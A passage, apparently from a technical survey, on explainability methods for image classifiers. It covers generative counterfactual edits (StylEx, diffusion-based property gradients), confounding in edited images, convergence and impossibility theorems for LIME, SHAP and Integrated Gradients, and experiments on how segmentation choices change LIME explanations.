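If the toy classifier's four regions are independent factors, each visible half the time, the information flow to the output is 0.55 bits from C, 0.05 each from A and B, and 0 from D. The flow from A and B together is 0.20 bits, twice the sum of their separate values, because they affect the output as a pair. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measure all the causal factors together, so their method can find such combinations.

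The generator could achieve a large information flow by drawing bizarre images to which the classifier responds strongly, much as an unconstrained mask can. The training objective therefore has a second term:

maximise I(α; *Y*) + λ × *D*(generated images, real images),

where *D* measures how well the generated images match the distribution of real ones. A suitable λ makes the images realistic without overwhelming the first term. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives a positive answer only if two independent measurements are both high. When λ is small, both learned factors raise the two measurements together, since this changes the output most. When λ is larger, the factors separate, because they also have to reproduce data in which the measurements vary independently.

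The user must choose *K*, *L* and λ, for which they propose the following procedure:

1. Start with no causal factors and train the generator only to match the data. Add β factors until the match stops improving.
2. Turn one β factor into an α factor, and raise λ until the match is about as good as in step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until the information flow stops growing, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

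For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one causal factor, α, and seven other factors, β. Changing α turned 3s into 8s and back, while changing the β factors altered features such as slant and thickness but not the classification. To explain the classification of a particular digit, one encodes the digit, varies α and looks at the resulting images. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the procedure gave two causal factors and four others. Replacing a causal factor with a random value greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, whereas replacing one of the others had almost no effect.

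The information flow also limits how much the causal factors can have missed. With three classes, it can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It reached 1.03 nats in the clothing experiment, which implies that the two α factors could be used to predict the classifier's answer with an error below 5 per cent. However, this result applies only to generated images. If real photographs contain a cue that the generator never reproduces, such as a shop's label in the corner, the information flow would not reflect that cue's effect on the classifier.

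The objective also does not determine what each causal factor means when there are several. Suppose α₁ controls sleeve length and α₂ controls the width of the garment. Rotating the axes would replace them with two new factors, each a mixture of both, without changing the mutual information or the distribution of the factors. The causal term therefore identifies the relevant factors only as a group and does not separate sleeve length from width.

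### How StylEx searches a generator

*Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, which is based on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. In StyleGAN2, many numbers called style coordinates control the generator's output. Earlier research found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute, such as whether a mouth is open.

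An ordinary GAN may not learn the details that matter to a particular classifier, so StylEx includes the classifier in training. An encoder turns a real image into a code, and the generator is trained to reconstruct the image from this code and the classifier's output. Training penalises differences between the copy and the original, and between the classifier's outputs on the two.

A search called AttFind then looks for coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class:

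1. Take a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. In each image, move every style coordinate up and down and record the change in the chosen class's logit.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
4. Remove the images in which this coordinate alone had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

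To explain one image, StylEx changes each of the selected coordinates and shows the changes with the largest effects on the classifier's output. If no single change alters the classification, StylEx can add changes one at a time until their combination does. For one diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together made the classifier return "healthy".

Changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classification of 91 per cent of leaf images and 100 per cent of retinal images, but only 25 per cent of pictures of cats and dogs. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 coordinates to reverse the classification of 94 per cent of their pictures. When the GAN was trained without the classifier, the share of classifications reversed fell to 58 per cent for leaves and to zero for retinas, because the generator produced only healthy eyes. Someone using that generator might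 have wrongly concluded that the classifier did not depend on signs of disease.

The coordinates have no names, so a person has to look at the edited images and decide what changed. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) avoids this step by using a vision-language model to list attributes that might matter. A text-to-image model then makes the changes, and the method identifies the attributes with the most influence. The explanations use named attributes, but they can't include any that are missing from the list.

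### Changing one property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, let the user name the property and then change it gradually in a single image. They use a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from noise and repeatedly removing the noise it predicts. Their version accepts an image and a written instruction, such as "change the fur color to black". At each step it makes one prediction without the instruction, *e*(∅), and one with it, *e*(*c*), and combines them:

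*e*(∅) + *s* × [*e*(*c*) − *e*(∅)].

Raising the guidance scale *s* makes the model follow the instruction more strongly. Raising it in steps therefore produces a series of pictures in which a pale dog becomes darker.

The classifier processes every picture in the series, and the expected property gradient magnitude is the average absolute rate at which its output changes:

E[|∇ₓ*F*|] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ |∇ₓ*F*(*I*ₓ)|,

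where *F* is the classifier's output, *I*ₓ is the picture at step *x*, and *n* is the number of pictures. A value of 0.01 means an average change of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, it is the absolute difference between the two outputs, which is the size of the causal concept effect for that image.

The intermediate pictures matter because an effect can reverse. Penzel and Denzler imagine a classifier that estimates age from photographs. The estimate might rise as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then fall as the hair becomes white or platinum blond, a fashionable colour among young people. Comparing only the first and last pictures would then suggest that hair colour had no effect. Random fluctuations can also give a high score, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the original order gives an unusual score.

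The method was tested on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. An unbiased network was trained on ordinary data, and two biased networks were trained on dark cats and pale dogs, and on pale cats and dark dogs. When a pale dog was darkened, the predicted class changed for both biased networks but not for the unbiased one. Yet the scores were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Over the 91 steps of the series, a score of 0.0110 adds up to a total change of about 1, as expected from a clean switch between classes. The unbiased network's score adds up to about 0.9, but its output never crossed the halfway mark, so it must have moved up and down. Because the score counts all of this movement, a user also needs to see the curve. On the full set of dark cats, the average scores separated the networks better, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the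 biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

The significance test was less informative, because a property can pass it and still have almost no influence. Darkening the background had a significant effect on all three networks, even one with a score of 0.00006.

The method can also show how a network changes during training. Penzel and Denzler greyed the hair of a young person in a photograph and measured the effect on networks that classify faces as young or old. In one network, DenseNet121, this effect rose and fell sharply from one round of training to the next, even though the network classified the original photograph correctly every time. Two versions of a network may therefore classify an image the same way but need different explanations.

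Other diffusion methods search for a counterfactual image, a changed version of the original that the classifier assigns to a different class, without starting from a named property. According to *FiRe* (2026), which reviews several of them, DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer the removal of noise towards the new class. ACE starts with an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful. FastDiME saves time by estimating the finished image in one step, but errors in this estimate can make the gradients unstable. A counterfactual image may differ from the original in several ways at once, so a person still has to work out which difference affected the classification.

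Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) combine this search with named concepts in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. Their diffusion model has a layer of concepts that a user can switch on or off, and the model then adjusts the relevant parts of the image. On face photographs, its edits changed the classification at least as often as those of earlier methods and stayed closer to the original image. They describe the edits as "respecting feature correlations", which helps realism but makes it harder to attribute the result to a single concept.

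### When an edit changes more than it should

All of these explanations are causal only to the extent that the generator is correct. Suppose a classifier's output is *u* × *c* + *v* × *d*, where *c* is the concept being tested and *d* is another property. If the generator also raises *d* by δ when it switches *c* from 0 to 1, the measured effect is *u* + *v*δ instead of *u*. If the classifier ignores *c*, so that *u* = 0, the entire measured effect is an error. Comparing images with and without a concept can produce the same kind of error, but here the correlation comes from the generator.

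*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on faces in which the older people are mostly men and the younger people mostly women. When asked to make a woman look older, the model may also make her look like a man. A gender classifier tested on such edits would then seem to depend on age. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels are almost never enough to determine the correct edit, because different causal models can produce the same data but imply different edited images. Even knowing which features influence which others is not enough in general.

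The example also raises the question of what counts as a correct edit. Pan and Bareinboim want the gender to stay the same but the hair to turn grey, since ageing causes grey hair. Goyal and colleagues' definition keeps every other concept fixed, including hair colour. Both effects of age are legitimate, but only the first includes its visible consequences, so an explanation that mentions "age" should specify which effect it describes.

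Goyal and colleagues accept that their VAE may have learned the same correlations, so that it draws cars when asked for bicycles. They argue that it still removes part of the confounding, and they propose two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a random label should have none. On coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 (out of a maximum of 0.2) for the class and 0.003 for the random label. These checks can expose a very poor generator, but neither tests whether the VAE has learned these correlations. A random label is not correlated with anything, so a VAE that always confused cars with bicycles could still pass.

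Their test on photographs of faces has a similar weakness. They did not know the true effect of blonde hair, so they used edits by another generative model, StarGAN, as the reference. The two models gave similar results, but their errors may also have been similar.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim only to separate what is relevant to the classifier from what is not, and do not expect their factors to match meaningful real-world features. They also state that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling choices. α and β are independent in the sense that the generator draws them independently, but this independence, like that of pixels in an image file, is a fact about how the altered images are made and not about the things in the photographs.

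This reply supports the limited but useful claim that when a classifier gives different outputs for an original and an edited image, the differences between the two images caused the change in output, however the edit was made. The description of those differences as "darker fur" or "older" may still be wrong.

Penzel and Denzler therefore recommend that a person inspect the edited images, and the appendix to their preprint, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), shows why. When they asked for a change to the background only, one edit mostly altered the animal and another replaced it. They then wrote a simple program to lighten or darken the edges of the picture, but the unbiased network began to classify some dogs as cats, probably because the shading had reached the animals. They point out that their editing model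 learned from pairs of images before and after a change, which gives it more information than ordinary photographs would. But those pairs were synthetic, so the model may have learned any errors in them.

People inspecting an edited image will notice if a dog has been replaced but not if a texture has changed faintly, and adversarial examples show that such faint changes can alter a classification. One safeguard is to encode and decode the image without changing any factor, then check whether the classifier's output stays the same. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured accuracy on images reconstructed this way as well as on the originals. This check detects damage from the reconstruction but not unwanted changes that occur only when a factor is edited.

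Pan and Bareinboim's solution is to let the user list the features that an edit must preserve, and they develop a method with a guarantee for those features. This suits someone editing a portrait. To explain a classifier, however, the user would have to list everything the classifier might respond to, which is what they are trying to find out.

Researchers can change some properties of an image without a generator. Penzel and Denzler blended real images of coloured patches into photographs of melanomas to test whether skin-lesion classifiers had learned to associate the patches with harmless moles. Networks trained on data with that association reacted far more strongly to the patches than the others did, and one of them, a ResNet18, began to classify the melanomas as harmless. In another experiment, they put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from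 all sides. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave the correct description its highest scores when the animals stood sideways and its lowest when they faced towards or away from the camera. This intervention was physical and the photographs were real, but the researchers had to suspect in advance that orientation mattered.

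## What mathematical analysis proves about attribution methods

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients calculate their scores from formulas, so mathematicians can prove properties of the scores without running a network. Some of these theorems are reassuring, and others limit what readers can infer from a score, although the limits are often narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

### What LIME's scores converge to

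LIME draws its altered images at random, so two runs on the same photograph give different scores. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, provided that the class score is bounded and the regression has no ridge penalty. The formula for these limits is complicated in general, but with a very wide kernel the limit for superpixel *j* is

β*ⱼ* = 2 × (E[*f* | *j* visible] − E[*f*]),

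where E[*f*] is the mean class score over all on/off patterns. For the toy classifier, the overall mean is ⅝ and the mean with C visible is 1, so C scores 2 × ⅜ = ¾, as before. The formula also shows that wide-kernel LIME and RISE give the same map after rescaling for any classifier, not just the toy one, as long as both use the same plain masks.

At every kernel width, the limit is linear in the classifier, so if a class score is the sum of two functions, its limiting LIME scores are the sums of the scores for those functions. An ensemble that averages the class scores of several networks therefore has the average of their limiting LIME scores. Linearity does not relate the LIME scores for a logit to those for the corresponding probability, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is not linear.

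Garreau and Mardaoui then apply the theory to classifiers so simple that the right explanation is obvious. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose that hidden superpixels turn black and that the shape extends over *p* superpixels. The output is 1 only when all *p* are visible, so the overall mean is 1/2*ᵖ*, and the mean with one of them visible is 1/2*ᵖ*⁻¹. With a wide kernel, each of the *p* superpixels scores

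2 × (1/2*ᵖ*⁻¹ − 1/2*ᵖ*) = 1/2*ᵖ*⁻¹,

and all the others score 0. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples, the scores were close to their predictions.

They find this result sensible because only the relevant superpixels get credit, and they share it equally. But the amount of credit depends on the segmentation. A superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a credit of 1, but if the same shape is split across six superpixels, each gets 1/32, less than 0.2 in total, although the classifier depends on the shape just as much. Their Shapley values would each be 1/6. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape also gets as much credit as one that contains half of it.

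The other simple case is a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ λ*ᵤxᵤ*. With baseline *r*, LIME gives a superpixel a score equal to the sum of λ*ᵤ*(*xᵤ* − *rᵤ*) over its pixels, whatever the kernel width. LIME's default baseline, the superpixel's own mean colour, therefore has another weakness. A classifier that measures the average brightness of a picture gives every pixel the same weight, and filling a superpixel with its mean leaves the average unchanged. LIME would score every superpixel 0, however many samples it used.

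### How many samples are enough

Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem also includes a sample size. With probability at least 1 − η, the scores are within ε of their limits if *n* is at least, up to a constant factor,

max(*M*, *M*²) × ε⁻² × *m*⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8*m*/η),

where *M* bounds the class score, *m* is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. For 60 superpixels, a class score between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the whole expression comes to about 10⁴³ samples. LIME's default is 1,000. A wide kernel would remove the exponential factor, but 60⁷ alone is nearly three trillion, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any map that a user could compute.

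The theorem gives a number of samples that is certainly enough, but the true requirement is probably far smaller, so the theorem doesn't show that 1,000 samples are too few. Experiments in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), which proves a similar theorem for text, suggest that having more features does less harm than the bound implies. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes the poor guarantee at small widths as its theorem's strongest limitation, but the problem is less serious for tables because their default width grows with the number of features.

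In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute LIME's slow convergence to tiny sample weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate the regression. They calculate that an image with half of its 20 superpixels hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ at a kernel width of 0.25, measuring distance by the number of hidden superpixels. With the distance that Garreau and Mardaoui give as the default for images, the weight is 0.50, so the diagnosis does not apply to the default software. GLIME's remedy is still a good one for narrow kernels. It samples images close to the original more often, instead of sampling all patterns equally and then giving most of them little weight. Tan, Tian and Li prove that this leads to the same limit.

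*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) derives a lower limit on the number of times a method must run the classifier. It treats each run as a message sent over a noisy line. If only five of 60 superpixels matter, there are about 5.5 million possible sets of five, so identifying the right one takes log₂(5.5 million), or about 22 bits of information. If each run supplies at most *c* bits, no method can reliably identify the set in fewer than 22/*c* runs. With 200 superpixels, the requirement rises to about 31 bits, so a finer map needs more information even when the classifier is the same.

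This argument assumes that a short linear explanation exists and treats the classifier's departures from it as random noise. A real network's departures are systematic, which makes *c* hard to estimate. In Karakaya and Ercetin's experiments, regressions like those in LIME and Kernel SHAP failed over a range of sample sizes at which an ideal decoder could have found the right set. This lower limit is far below 10⁴³, so only repeated runs can show how unstable LIME is at 1,000 samples.

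### When LIME agrees with Integrated Gradients

For a linear classifier, Integrated Gradients gives pixel *u* the attribution λ*ᵤ*(*xᵤ* − *rᵤ*). The LIME score of a superpixel therefore equals the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients attributions, if both methods use the same baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui extend this result to smooth classifiers by replacing each one with a linear approximation, whose weights are the gradients averaged along the path from the baseline to the image. The LIME scores of this approximation are again sums of Integrated Gradients attributions.

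They tested whether the approximation is good for real networks, but did not prove it. For each network, they compared the top five superpixels from LIME with the top five from summed Integrated Gradients on 1,000 images. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.05 for a random choice from 60. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with 12 layers, and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a much larger network. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists typically shared two or three of their five superpixels.

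The scores differed considerably in size even where the lists agreed, as they do for the toy classifier. The link does not hold at all for classifiers that are not smooth. The output of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients returns only zeros.

For a smooth network, 20 gradients may thus give a rough idea of what LIME would find with 1,000 runs. But agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is faithful, because they share a baseline and may share the errors it causes.

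### An impossibility theorem, premise by premise

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the class score would respond if one pixel, or a group of pixels, changed a little. The user has two hypotheses, for instance that the score would stay the same and that it would rise, and must choose between them by looking at the attribution. The theorem has four premises:

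1. The attribution method is complete, like Integrated Gradients: its attributions add up to the change in the class score from the baseline to the image.
2. The method is linear, in a narrower sense than the one used for LIME above. If the class score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution is the one that its own function would receive alone.
3. The baseline has values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
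4. The classifier could be any member of a rich class. Whatever the behaviour inside that range, the class contains classifiers that behave that way there and follow any two-piece linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, because they can reproduce piecewise linear functions exactly.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

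A small example contains most of the proof. Suppose that a pixel has brightness 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and the user wants to know how changing the brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 affects the output. Consider three classifiers whose outputs depend only on this pixel, and are 0 when it is black and 0.5 at its actual brightness. As the brightness increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the first classifier's output stays at 0.5, the second's rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the third's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Linearity means that only this pixel's own function affects its attribution, and completeness then fixes the attribution at 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for all three.

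Under any rule for interpreting the attribution, a user must treat these classifiers alike. If the user answers "the output would change" with probability τ, the answer is right with probability τ for the rising classifier and 1 − τ for the flat one. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a biased coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can construct such classifiers for any pair of behaviours and any value of the attribution, so a more sophisticated rule would not help.

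The theorem rules out two common inferences: that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would increase the output, and that the classifier ignores a feature with an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that drew the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem does not make the attributions wrong, since in the example the output would fall by exactly the attributed 0.5 if the pixel turned black. The plain gradient does distinguish the three classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always succeeds for small enough changes, although it does not show how small they have to be.

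It may be too strict to require the rule to work for every classifier in the class, including absurd ones that look at a single pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average result for the functions *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, and for a certain range of baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of these functions.

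They also tested trained networks on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They used each attribution method to predict whether brightening or darkening a pixel by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. The gradient and a version of LIME did no better, even though the theorem does not cover them, so completeness and linearity were probably not the main cause. A single pixel has very little influence on an image classifier, and poor predictions about single pixels are weak evidence of poor predictions about whole regions.

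### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the classifier on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether a pixel matters within some range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. This test gives no false positives. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

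The number of classifier runs needed depends on how many features may vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a classifier whose output changes no faster than its input. Detecting a 1 per cent change in output from 5 per cent changes in the pixels, with more than 90 per cent reliability, takes about 20,000 runs. By the same formula, one pixel would take five runs and 20 pixels about 200 million. Searching every possible change to a superpixel of several hundred pixels is infeasible. For most trained networks, moreover, nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the output can change.

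A narrower question takes far less work to answer. For example, running the network once on an altered image shows whether it would still report a tumour if a particular marker in the corner of the scan were painted over. The last step of ReX is a direct query of this kind, although it tests only the chosen baseline.

### Are trained classifiers better behaved than the worst case?

Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theorem leaves out any structure that real data and training give a network. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much structure would be enough to make explanations informative. They start from the set of functions that the classifier might be, given what the user already knows. Seeing the prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. Their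 definition of "informative" is a very weak requirement, met if the explanation can exclude at least one pattern of outputs, on a random sample of other inputs, that the prediction alone would have allowed.

Gradients are uninformative if the classifier could be any differentiable function, even one with a limit on the size of its gradient. A function can have any slope at the image and change direction a tiny distance away. For example, adding tiny ripples to a straight line is enough to make its gradient uninformative. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

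Günther and colleagues also consider a classifier with two inputs that are always equal in real data. SHAP combines the actual value of one with a different value of the other, so it depends on the classifier's output for inputs that never occur. They show, for simple step functions, that one can change those outputs to produce the required SHAP values without altering the output on any real input. Two image classifiers could likewise agree on every photograph but have different heat maps because they respond differently to photographs masked with grey rectangles.

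Some explanations are informative however complex the classifier is. One is a rule that guarantees the same class for every input that satisfies it. An abductive explanation gives the same kind of guarantee, but ReX's usual output does not.

Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. They cite earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image networks look noisy, while those of networks trained to resist adversarial examples often make sense to people. This fits their theory, since such training probably makes the output change more smoothly, but it shows only that the gradients are plausible. The objection that real networks are well behaved may be correct for some networks, but it needs evidence about the network in question, which high accuracy on photographs does not provide.

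### Correlated features and retrained networks

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two of these terms have unusual meanings here. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher attribution. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might have produced. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is unrelated to whether attributions add up to a total.

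The four-line proof starts from two models that training can produce, one relying more on feature *j* and the other more on feature *k*. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say *j*. If the ranking is stable, it also puts *j* first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model, which relies more on *k*. The harder step is to show that correlated features lead to such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is inevitable when the features are interchangeable and training involves some randomness.

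Someone explaining one fixed classifier can avoid the contradiction, because there is no second model. Sorting that classifier's attributions gives a ranking that is faithful and, apart from ties, complete. Caraker and colleagues compared explanations of one neural network with explanations across retrained networks, using 30 measurements of breast tumours. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped more than 10 per cent of the time. When they ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on one network, between 4 and 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, depending on the number of background samples. Across 20 retrained networks, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable.

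Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too, so retrained image classifiers may well rely on different parts of the same animal. The theorem doesn't establish this, since two pixels in a photograph are rarely interchangeable, and the evidence comes mostly from tabular data. If they do, a heat map of a wolf could be faithful to one network and wrong about its replacement. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. That makes sense for someone studying which measurements predict cancer, but the average may not describe the one network a hospital has installed.

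Their paper also misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what follows when a method has both.

### From a theorem to a particular network

A formula that holds for every classifier also holds for the network a user has to explain. For example, if filling superpixels with their mean colour never changes a network's output, LIME will give every superpixel a weight of zero, whatever else is true of the network. The impossibility theorems prove only that misleading cases exist among networks of a certain kind. They do not model photographs or training in enough detail to show how common such cases are among actual networks.

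Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Proofs can make those assumptions explicit, but they cannot confirm that an assumption is true of a network with millions of coefficients. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging, where a wrong lead does little harm. A doctor who wants to rely on a heat map of a brain scan needs stronger evidence, and can get some by changing the highlighted region in realistic ways and running the network again.

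## Experiments that vary segmentation, kernel width and other settings

The theorems about LIME apply to a given choice of superpixels, kernel width and baseline. A user has to choose all three, usually by accepting the software's defaults, and the formulas do not determine which choice is right. Several research groups have therefore varied the settings while keeping the image and the classifier fixed, to find out how much of an explanation comes from the settings rather than the classifier.

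### Superpixels on scanned documents

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, is reasonable for a photograph of a goldfinch, where a yellow patch is probably part of the bird, but it splits a scanned invoice into irregular fragments of text and margin.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of dividing a page into regions. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes, and explained its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that it often confused. They used up to 8,000 samples and blacked out the hidden regions. Besides quickshift, they tried SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position and gives more compact superpixels. They also tried a plain 4 × 4 grid, boxes drawn around each piece of text by text-recognition software, and combinations of those boxes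 with grids covering the rest of the page.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² of the surrogate | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
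| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement is the rank correlation between the scores from two runs on the same page, so a value of 1 means both runs ranked the regions in the same order. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. With quickshift, two runs often gave quite different rankings.

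Telnoff and colleagues attribute the gains to regions that match the structure of a document, but the number of regions probably explains the gains in stability better. The most stable option was the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores that structure and cuts through lines of text. When they kept the text boxes and divided the background more finely, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Agreement also tended to be lower on pages with more regions. The regression should produce this pattern, because the true scores become smaller and closer together when more regions share the same total effect, while the random error in each score depends mainly on the number of samples. The same error therefore reorders more of the scores.

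The differences in the other columns are harder to explain by numbers alone. SLIC was much more stable than quickshift, yet its surrogates fitted the network worse. Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores by a wide margin, but adding a single region for the rest of the page cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, although the boxes had not changed. This may be because the paper around the text is never blacked out with text boxes alone, whereas about half of the samples with the extra region show text on a black page. If so, the differences between rows partly reflect how the network responds to different kinds of altered page.

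### A shortcut that superpixels hid

Better evidence for text boxes comes from a known fault in the data. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that correlates with their class. Earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. One of those studies also found that ordinary LIME explanations did not reveal this reliance.

Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. When the segments were text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. When the segments were SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. Someone looking at the usual picture of five highlighted superpixels would have missed the shortcut on those ten pages.

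The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because the 15 pages were chosen based on the text-box results. A fairer count would also include any pages on which only SLIC ranked the code first. But other researchers had already established that such networks use the codes, so explanations that highlight the codes are at least more believable than those that don't.

It is less clear why SLIC missed the codes. Telnoff and colleagues think that it merged them with the surrounding background, which diluted their scores. Merging alone should not have this effect, because blacking out a superpixel that contains the whole code still removes the code. Splitting a code between superpixels could dilute its score, as with Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector. Using more regions also adds noise, which could push a code down the ranking. Covering the code on each page and rerunning the network would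 show how much the code mattered on that page.

### Object-shaped regions in photographs

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared segmentation methods using a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they measured the overlap between LIME's top superpixel and the area that people had marked as the parasite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.52 for quickshift with default settings, 0.89 for quickshift with tuned settings, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for compact watershed.

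These numbers mostly reflect how well the superpixels fit the parasite's shape. Schallner and colleagues tuned the segmentation algorithms to maximise the overlap that they report, and a superpixel can match a parasite's outline only if the segmentation produces one of that shape. The network might have been using the parasite in all four cases. Still, the experiment shows that someone comparing LIME's output with medical knowledge could judge the same network differently after changing the segmentation.

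In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) came closer to separating the effect of the regions' shape from the effect of their number. Their method, DSEG-LIME, gets its regions from Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. They adjusted four conventional segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions, 21 on average. They then explained the outputs of EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network, for 100 photographs, highlighting up to three regions in each.

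When the numbers of regions were matched, the difference in stability nearly disappeared. The standard deviation of a region's score over 16 runs averaged 0.010 with Segment Anything and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other algorithms. This supports the view that the number of regions caused much of the instability on documents. The algorithms may have differed more in the stability of their rankings than of their scores, because the scores were more unequal with Segment Anything, and small changes are less likely to reorder unequal scores.

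The regions' shape mattered much more when Knab and colleagues removed them. Removing the highlighted regions changed the network's answer for 72 of the 100 photographs with Segment Anything, but for 33 to 44 with the other algorithms. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the answer about equally often, for 77 photographs with Segment Anything and 68 to 79 with the others. Part of Segment Anything's advantage in removal is due to size, because its object-shaped explanations covered 17 per cent of the image and the others covered 12 to 15 per cent. The advantage also depended on the network. For a small ConvNext, removal changed the answer for 67 photographs with Segment Anything and 64 with SLIC.

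A segment that contains a whole gorilla cannot show whether the network uses the face, the fur or the outline. DSEG-LIME has an optional second stage that divides the most important segments into parts and scores them again. After this stage, removing the explanation changed EfficientNetB4's prediction for 45 photographs, down from 72. Much of the earlier success seems to have come from treating the object as one piece. When people rated how well the explanations matched their intuition, they gave the object-shaped ones 4.16 out of 5 and none of the others more than 3.25, but these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness to the network.

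### Three hundred combinations

The experiments described so far varied the regions but kept LIME's regression. Pihlgren and Främling also varied the sampling, the scoring rule and the smoothing, in more than 300 combinations. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, which took nearly a billion runs of the networks. The table gives averages of their deletion-based measure, symmetric relevance gain, in per cent, and higher values are better.

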